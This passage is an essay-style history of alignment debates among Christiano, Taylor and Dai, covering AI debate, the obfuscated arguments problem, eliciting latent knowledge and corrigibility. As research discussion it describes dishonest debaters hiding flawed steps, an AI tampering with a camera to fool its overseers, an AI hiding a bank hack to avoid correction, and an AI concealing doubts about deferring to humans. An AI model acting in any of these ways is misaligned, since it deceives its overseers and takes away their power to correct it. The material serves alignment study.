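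In *Debate update*, Barnes and Christiano described experiments in which human debaters and judges tried debate on physics questions. They stopped several tricks, such as evasion and ambiguous wording, by changing the rules, but they could not fix what they called the obfuscated arguments problem. A dishonest debater can build a long argument with a false step in it, without either side knowing where that step is. The honest debater can only insist that there must be one. If one of 10,000 steps is wrong, a judge who checks 100 at random has a 1% chance of finding it.

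Barnes and Christiano illustrate the problem with RSA-2048, a large number that is known not to be prime, although nobody knows its factors. The dishonest debater claims that it has no factors below some value and none above it. At least one claim is false, but an opponent who could reliably identify the false claim each time the range was split further could factor the number. The dishonest debater can likewise say that the honest side's proof must contain an error somewhere. Here a judge might notice that one argument is more suspicious than the other. In the physics debates, Barnes and Christiano saw no way to tell the honest argument from the dishonest one.

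A dishonest debater can construct such arguments by a fairly general method. They pick a supporting claim that is probably true if their answer is right and has about an even chance of being true if the answer is wrong. They assume the claim and repeat the process. After enough rounds, they have either reached something true or collected enough false assumptions to defend almost anything.

Barnes and Christiano concluded that their earlier hope had been "overly optimistic" and that the problem might limit amplification as well as debate. They thought that with bounded debaters, people could trust only conclusions in a much smaller class called MA, roughly those with a proof short enough to check directly. This strongly supports Taylor's first objection. The theorems were correct, but they did not carry over because they omitted the limits on computation that she had said any useful analysis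 would need. The episode favors Christiano on her second objection, since a plausible idea led to experiments that revealed a precise obstacle.

A 2025 protocol called prover–estimator debate is meant to handle arguments with a hidden flaw. One AI, the prover, breaks a claim into smaller claims, and the other, the estimator, gives a probability for each. The prover then has to identify which estimates are wrong. The estimator doesn't need to find the flaw, because if the prover hasn't located it either, the estimator can choose probabilities that the prover can't exploit. Under the protocol's assumptions, an honest debater can win with about as much computation as its opponent. The main assumption is stability, meaning that small changes in the probabilities of the smaller claims don't change the overall answer much.

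That result is about bounded agents, so it supplies part of what Taylor found missing. It changes the question from whether the honest side can win to how many important arguments are stable, which somebody would have to investigate. It also assumes that the human judge is competent on small questions. A speaker in *Empirical Progress on Debate*, a talk from the research organisation FAR.AI, notes that it is unclear how to reward a model well during training when both debaters are wrong. The speaker expects this to be solvable, but perhaps only with far more human effort and computing power.

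### Why Christiano changed direction

In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Paul Christiano*, from August 2019, Christiano doubted that the algorithm people ended up using would resemble anything they could then write down for iterated amplification. He still put the chance of solving alignment on paper in advance at one in three or better. He argued that researchers shouldn't infer much from a few failed attempts at a problem, because many such problems are solved after ten years of work.

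By 2021 he had a more specific reason for looking elsewhere. He told Daniel Filan, the host of AXRP, that decomposition can't recover everything a network learns from data. Splitting up the question "How tall is the Eiffel Tower?" won't produce the answer, because someone has to measure the tower or read what others found. People could in principle break learning down by going through all the training data themselves, but iterated amplification also needs the trained AI to be able to do each smaller task, and a network that can state the tower's height may be unable to look it up.

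Taylor had identified a similar mismatch four years earlier, when she said that a theory of learning would not explain human deliberation. Christiano now found that deliberation, even by a vast tree of people, would not reproduce what a machine had learned.

Christiano's first remedy was to give the people a reference manual. Training would search for the manual that best helped them make predictions, and they would then decompose tasks taking its contents as given. But a neural network can store a simulation as billions of numbers, and a manual that long would be very hard to search for and of little use to a reader. He therefore looked for ways to get the knowledge out of the network directly. He told Filan that, after years of mostly writing code, he now spent his time at whiteboards.

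The result was *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), a new problem statement from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), where Christiano then worked. It describes a hypothetical AI that guards a diamond in a vault. The AI predicts what a camera will show after each possible plan, and people choose the plan with the best-looking video. Some plans replace the diamond with a fake or tamper with the camera. The AI must in some sense have this information, since it predicts the video correctly. The problem is how to train the AI to report it.

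The obvious approach, training a "reporter" on cases where people know the answer, could produce either of two very different reporters, because both would do equally well in training. One translates what the AI knows into human terms. The other works out what a person would believe after watching the video, so it gives the wrong answer whenever the tampering is good enough to fool people. If the human labels contain mistakes, the second will even score better in training.

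Christiano and colleagues approached this problem with a game. A "builder" proposes a training strategy, and a "breaker" describes a possible world in which it fails. The breaker's story can be unrealistic as long as it is consistent, because the researchers want a strategy that works in the worst case. In their main test case, both the AI and the human reason with a Bayes net, a diagram of variables and the probabilities that connect them. This gives the researchers a formal model of the human, though they don't think it is accurate.

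The builder-breaker game is a good answer to Taylor's complaint about plausibility, because it gives researchers a way to disprove claims about alignment. A single counterexample is enough to reject a strategy, and it shows the builder what to fix. The game can't prove such claims, since a strategy may survive only because the breaker failed to think of a counterexample.

In the report, ARC said it expected significant progress by the end of 2022, either toward a solution or toward a clear sense of why the problem was hard. ARC called the problem central to alignment and offered prizes for ideas. *Prizes for ELK proposals* described it as "currently unsolved in the worst case" and said ARC's researchers had a counterexample to every strategy they had thought of.

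Christiano was by then interested in why a network behaves as it does, as well as how. He told Filan that it isn't enough for a network's answers to be consistent. He wanted training to favour networks whose answers are consistent for a simple reason, such as a single connection inside the network, over networks whose answers are consistent by a complicated accident. In 2022 this interest led him to formal heuristic arguments, which are meant to be less strict than a proof but to explain more about a network's behaviour than a test does.

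## How can anyone justify trust in reasoning they cannot inspect?

In 2017, Wei Dai asked Christiano what would give people good grounds to trust an AI built by repeated amplification and distillation if nobody could directly check its conclusions or fully follow its reasoning. Christiano's interest in why a network behaves as it does later brought him closer to this question.

Dai was glad to see Taylor's post. In a comment on the Effective Altruism Forum, he had worried that Christiano's approach looked more promising than MIRI's only because it had received less criticism and at most a tenth as much online discussion. He told Taylor that she had been one of at least four people he knew with unpublished objections.

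Some archived copies of the thread under *Current thoughts on Paul Christano's research agenda* omit the commenters' names, but the two main commenters are easy to identify as Paul Christiano and Wei Dai. One calls himself Paul, and the other reuses terms from "Three Approaches to 'Friendliness'", a 2013 post listed under Dai's name in *Timeline of Wei Dai publications*.

### Two routes to confidence

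Christiano agreed with Taylor that people need to understand deliberation better before they can be confident in any alignment scheme. Dai could think of only two kinds of understanding that would be enough.

With a white-box understanding, researchers know why the reasoning is good. They can define ideal reasoning formally, explain why the definition is right, and show that a particular algorithm is a good approximation to it. Researchers who have only a black-box understanding know that the results are good but not why. They define ideal reasoning as whatever a group of people would conclude after deliberating in an ideally safe and supportive environment. Such a group might not always reach the same answer, so the researchers have to show that the AI produces nearly the same distribution of answers as the group would.

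Dai thought Christiano's design ruled out a white-box understanding, because it contains a machine-learned imitation of human behaviour that nobody can analyse. He also doubted that the design would pass the black-box test. Christiano's main proposal for amplification was meta-execution, which combines many short, separate steps of human-like judgment into a long chain of reasoning. Dai saw no reason to expect this to reach the same conclusions as an ideal group, unless the parts were something like highly accurate computer emulations of people.

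Dai also did not see how experiments could settle the matter in time. They would require data on what the ideal group would eventually conclude, which nobody can collect for philosophical questions. Even if the AI matched the group on every tested question, it might differ on untested ones. Dai also expected people to explore many sets of rules for discussion and to leave themselves ways of changing them. So instead of having an AI simply follow agreed rules, researchers would have to predict which rules, if any, the group would finally settle on.

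Christiano thought this standard was too high for an AI that only had to be competent and leave people in control. He hoped to show only that deliberation can become smarter without introducing "bad" optimisation, by which he tentatively meant the incorrigible kind. People could test competence empirically. The absence of bad optimisation is harder to define, but he thought it was easier to show than the correctness of a whole process. Showing that a process is correct might even require showing that it is free of bad optimisation, since good reasoners probably need a "cognitive immune system".

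Dai replied that an AI that can't work out what he would value on reflection is incompetent in an important way, and probably in other ways too. This is a fair warning about testing, because people can measure competence only where they know how to grade it. But Christiano's requirement is weaker than Dai's. A lawyer, for example, can serve a client well without knowing what the client would believe after a century of thought.

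### The toaster, the solver and the textbook

Christiano tested Dai's two options against ordinary objects. He imagined a toaster designed by an engineer less capable than himself in every respect. He would watch the work to make sure the engineer did nothing tricky, then check that the toaster made toast. He would have no mathematical understanding of how the engineer thinks, and using the toaster would slightly change his own later thinking, if only by changing what he ate. He would still use it and trust his future self's reasoning. He asked whether the same was true of a relativity textbook or a SAT solver, a program that looks for values that make a logical formula true.

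Dai first assumed that the reasoner was an AI. The AI could show that the toaster had no influence on its reasoning, check the solver's answers, and examine the textbook for anything manipulative. He worried about "opaque" objects, meaning complex ones not designed to be easy to reason about. An ordinary microprocessor is opaque because it may contain hidden flaws or backdoors, while one designed to be provably correct is transparent.

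Christiano didn't think such checks were enough. He doubted that a solution from an arbitrarily powerful adversary was safe to use for anything, even if it satisfied the formula. For example, a formula might encode the requirements for a bridge. Millions of designs may satisfy it, and a hostile solver can pick one that collapses for a reason the requirements don't cover. Someone in the thread suggested in reply that people could at least use the solver to break encryption. This looks like an exception, because usually only one key fits, so the adversary can't choose a harmful solution over a safe one.

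Dai then argued that people trust toasters and textbooks without inspecting how they work. From experience, a toaster seems to make little difference to what someone eventually concludes. A reader with enough time could work out relativity without a textbook, and any remaining effect of the textbook is lost in the ordinary randomness of human thought. People might come to trust meta-execution in the same way after long use. But Dai worried that a textbook may contain subtle mistakes that mislead its readers on a few questions. A superintelligent rival could exploit those mistakes, though nobody today can.

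If a reasoner gets one question in a billion wrong and questions arrive at random, it has only a 0.1% chance of failing in a million questions. But an adversary who knows a question it gets wrong can make it fail by asking that question once. A good record in ordinary use is therefore weak evidence of safety under attack. The threat has become more realistic since 2017 because AI models are now good at finding bugs, even in proof checkers.

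However, Dai's answer leaves out that the engineer in the example is weaker than Christiano and works under his supervision. Christiano designed ALBA to recreate that situation in every round of training. If ALBA succeeded, trust could rest on supervision, without a theory of good reasoning or a comparison with an ideal group. Whether it can succeed is the problem of informed oversight, which the toaster example doesn't solve.

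### What short steps leave out

Dai also doubted that meta-execution's short-term behaviour was much of a guide to its long-term behaviour. When people hear an argument, their minds change in ways they can't fully put into words, but meta-execution keeps only the written output of each short step. According to a further comment, almost certainly also Dai's, a system that discards the unwritten changes every ten minutes, or every day, may be unable to reproduce what a brain does over a longer period. The loss matters most if the aim is to follow a person's natural path of thought, and less if there is an objective benchmark to hit.

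This objection is weaker against Christiano's goal than against Dai's, because Christiano was not trying to reproduce anyone's path of thought. It is still relevant to whether the system can be competent, as Christiano's later doubts about decomposition suggest.

Dai also wondered whether it made sense to work out every detail of amplification before knowing that a realistic design would use it. According to AI Impacts' summary, Christiano thought in 2019 that the work would probably share subproblems with whatever turned out to be important.

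### How much help people need, and what alignment costs

A few months earlier, in a comment under Taylor's post about messy and principled AI, Dai had named two issues on which he was more pessimistic than either Christiano or MIRI. One was how much support and error correction people need to work out their real values. MIRI thought they need a lot. Christiano's approach required people to manage with much less, and his recent designs had them handling, under time pressure, potentially hostile messages from superintelligent AIs.

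Dai thought nobody understood philosophy well enough to be optimistic. Without experiments or proofs to check their ideas, people tend to diverge, as they do in politics and religion. He expected that understanding how philosophy works, well enough to build that understanding into an AI, would take decades even after someone found a workable approach.

A reply that appears to be Taylor's offered a test case in which an AI keeps a group of people in a secure box, gathers resources on their behalf, and asks them after 100 years what to do. The group can settle some questions then and leave the rest for another century. Dai thought the 10,000 smartest, sanest and most philosophically able people might give a reasonable answer. They would have to be capable of eventually solving every important philosophical problem, and of leaving enormous power unused until they knew how to use it safely.

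Christiano thought one person thinking for a day would be enough. That person would only have to make some progress toward becoming smarter while keeping the same values, and could then continue from there. The main question is whether a long series of such steps can get stuck or go astray. Christiano thought this risk was about the same in the box as anywhere else people deliberate, which is somewhat reassuring only if ordinary deliberation is going well.

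Dai also disagreed about cost, because he expected aligned AI to be more complex than unaligned AI and therefore more expensive to design, maintain and secure. A human controller at the core of a system is a point of attack that a machine with a simple built-in goal doesn't have. The expected expense also made Dai doubt Christiano's plan to keep going until he found a fundamental obstruction. Dai argued that efficient aligned AIs are almost certainly possible, so there may be no such obstruction, but they may take much longer to build for many "messy" reasons.

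He also expected philosophical mistakes to be costly, and a dispute about bargaining shows how. Christiano suggested that two equally powerful AIs, A and B, could merge into one agent that gains control of resources and later flips a coin to decide which of them gets to use that control. Dai objected that this is fair only if both are indifferent to risk. Suppose there are 100 units of resources, the winner gets 99 and the loser gets 1. If A's utility is proportional to its resources, the coin flip is worth 50 units to A, the same as an even split. If B's utility is the logarithm of its resources, the flip is worth only

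√(99 × 1) ≈ 10 units.

An AI in B's position that hadn't thought this through could give up most of what it had. Christiano replied that A could force something like a coin flip anyway, by making risky bets until it had either lost everything or could win a war outright. He considered bargaining a separate problem from alignment, and didn't see how such problems could change the value of alignment work by more than about a factor of two.

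### The dilemma of 2018

Christiano's case now depended heavily on corrigibility, and in *Can corrigibility be learned safely?* (2018) Dai asked how an AI could acquire it. Security amplification protects an overseer by showing them only small pieces of a task, since a long message may contain something that corrupts its reader. But people can't use all of their knowledge on small pieces. For example, a translator knows far more about a language than they can state, and needs to see a whole sentence in context to use that knowledge.

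Dai thought the same was true of being helpful. When he tried to be corrigible, he formed a picture of the user, used it to interpret the request, and looked for an action that respected the user's values and kept the user in control. Most of this depended on knowledge and judgment he couldn't put into words. Training on large inputs therefore risks learning from a corrupted overseer, while training on small ones produces an overseer that is too literal and has little idea of what the user wants.

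Christiano had already accepted some of this loss by proposing an "impoverished overseer" who can respond only to the billion most common queries. A vocabulary of 1,000 words allows a billion three-word sequences, most of them nonsense. Once amplified, the system could learn what it lacked from texts and other people. Dai replied that if the overseer contributes so little, it's unclear why this is better than training a network directly on those sources. The other people can also be corrupted, so the choice between large and small inputs comes up again.

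Christiano replied by using a narrower meaning of corrigibility. Dai imagined asking an AI to make him some money and having it hack into his bank undetected, not knowing that he would think this wrong. Christiano called that a failure of competence. He would consider the AI incorrigible if it had avoided detection because it knew that Dai would otherwise correct it. An AI must take active steps to subvert correction in this way, so Christiano thought people could more plausibly prevent it than prevent every misunderstanding.

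He described a plan with three steps:

1. Reliably avoid incorrigible behaviour.
2. Work out whether this creates a "basin of attraction", a range of starting points from which the system moves toward good outcomes as people correct it.
3. Make the AI competent enough to start inside the basin.

He thought the bank hack was easy to avoid and not severe enough to push a system out. He said Dai's worries probably applied most to the third step.

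This is a good answer to the charge that the AI would turn against its users, but it leaves much of the dilemma unresolved. An AI has to understand people fairly well to keep them informed. A very literal AI might tell its user nothing false and still leave them with no idea what it was doing.

Much also depends on the questions that people inside the system ask. If they ask which behaviour is best according to a set of values, the answer may be to stop the user from interfering, because interference would lower the score. Christiano recommended asking what to do given that these values are their best guess at what the user wants. They then have a reason to learn more from the user, and they should reject any step they notice that takes away the user's power to intervene. Even someone asking for the fastest way to make toast should also ask about its drawbacks. Christiano admitted that he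 didn't know exactly what an overseer should do to be corrigible.

Later language models learn from whole documents and are much less literal than the overseer Dai described. They also process long passages that anyone may have written, an exposure that security amplification was supposed to remove.

### Taylor's estimate of the difficulty

Five weeks after her critique, Taylor wrote a post arguing that aligning advanced AI is probably extremely hard. It centers on "autopoietic" systems, which maintain themselves and can keep expanding without help. Examples include a group of people on an island who can survive and develop technology, and an economy of robots that repair and build each other. A car is not autopoietic, and neither is a moon base that needs supplies from Earth.

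Taylor argued that if an AI system of this kind does all its own thinking, its designers have to write a computer program that answers the question of what is good. She thought the same problem remained for systems that receive less than a million hours of human input, roughly a year's work for 500 people, and then do a vast amount of thinking alone. She compared them to an artificial planet that runs at enormous speed and occasionally pauses to ask someone a question. Christiano replied that a competitive system could use a great many human hours in the future, as long as it used relatively few at the start.

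Taylor read Christiano's plan as an attempt to "seed" such a system with human activity, so that it would grow with little oversight and still do things people would endorse. She thought that getting corrigibility right in this sense required solving very difficult philosophical problems, and she wasn't sure whether they were easier or harder than the ones MIRI faced. But she agreed with Christiano that if alignment turned out not to be very hard, corrigibility would probably be the reason.

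Taylor's snap judgment was that humanity had about a 1% chance of solving the problem within 20 years. She said she had tried to solve it and found no way to make progress on the really hard parts. Dai, who was usually more pessimistic than Taylor, thought this was a bit low because success could also come from inferring people's goals from their behaviour, imitating people directly, or emulating whole brains. Taylor raised her estimate to 2% but said she was not sure why, so both figures are better read as signs of her discouragement than as measured probabilities.

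Taylor and Dai had similar doubts for different reasons. Both thought human deliberation was the part of the scheme nobody could explain. Taylor wanted a theory of reasoners with limited computing power, but Dai thought even a good theory would not justify trust in a design that contained an opaque network. Taylor stressed that feedback can't account for philosophical skill, while Dai stressed that nobody has the right answers to check an AI's philosophy against. Taylor expected ALBA to fall behind rivals whose power came from something other than learning. Dai expected aligned systems to fall behind even rivals that used the same techniques.

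Taylor and Dai disagreed more clearly about AI that only extends what people do, as the internet does. Taylor called this "just another technology". She thought it could be as dangerous as a very big gun, but that people can deal with guns without solving philosophy. Dai imagined a system that produces the most convincing arguments for any conclusion, tailored to any audience. To defend against that, people would need to distinguish correct arguments from merely persuasive ones, which he considered a hard philosophical problem. Taylor suggested avoiding whatever drives people insane and staying saner than everyone else, though she hadn't fully worked this out.

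Christiano compared manipulative arguments to malware. People don't want anyone to manipulate them, so an AI that carried out their wishes would keep manipulative text away from them. Dai asked how the AI would know whom to trust when a user's friends might already be corrupted. Filtering out strangers is a practical task, but deciding which friends to trust is difficult because people also rely on each other to find out what they value.

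### Later views

Christiano remained fairly optimistic about corrigibility. In 2022 he compared training an AI to breeding animals. He thought that if people carefully bred humans to be friendly and corrigible, those humans would quite likely stay that way throughout the range of present human behaviour. If the smartest of the friendly humans ran the programme, it might break down only far beyond present human abilities. The analogy makes the basin of attraction easier to imagine, but breeders already understand their animals' minds fairly well and can observe the animals for years.

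A researcher at ARC, which Christiano founded, has since described a way to examine a model's internals without a theory of ideal reasoning. Researchers would watch the model during training, detect structure as it forms, and use that structure to estimate the probability of a catastrophic failure. They would then train the model to lower that estimate. Unlike ordinary testing, this method doesn't require a failure to occur first. If a model fails catastrophically once in ten million uses, a million tests have about a 90% chance of finding no such failure.

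This could answer Dai's worry about rare cases, if it works. But the estimate also depends on a description of the inputs the model will receive, and a clever adversary would look for inputs the description left out.

Dai was still arguing his side in November 2025, when he included iterated amplification in *Problems I've Tried to Legibilize*, a list of AI safety problems he had tried to make clear to others. He explained why he does this in *Legible vs illegible AI safety problems* (2025). He argued that company leaders and governments are unlikely to deploy an AI while it has a problem they can understand, so solving such a problem mostly brings deployment forward. Problems they can't see don't delay deployment, so Dai thinks it is more important to make those problems understandable than to work on solutions.

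Dai has also come to oppose the combination of competence and human control that Christiano offered him in 2017. In *A conflict between AI alignment and philosophical competence*, he argues that people are rather poor at strategy and philosophy, so a corrigible AI would often have to accept "correction" from people who are wrong about very important matters, which is hard to justify to an AI that knows better. An AI might also realise that it shouldn't be so certain that it ought to align with humans, and hide that belief.

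Christiano could reply that an AI might defer to people for a reason similar to the one that leads civil servants to carry out policies they think are mistaken. They do so because governments work better when officials don't overrule ministers. But the AI would have to keep finding its reason convincing as its judgment became increasingly better than people's, and nobody has shown that training can produce such an agent.

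AI may also become much better at some things than at philosophy. In Forethought's *Could AI help solve philosophy*, Dai and the interviewer Fin Moorhouse discussed whether the wisdom of leading AIs must lag dangerously behind their skill in coding, mathematics and science. Dai now thinks that questions about values require at least a breakthrough in understanding the right way to deliberate, one convincing enough for everyone to accept. He thinks people adopt moral views partly to gain status and lose status by admitting this, an obstacle that technical advances may be unable to remove.
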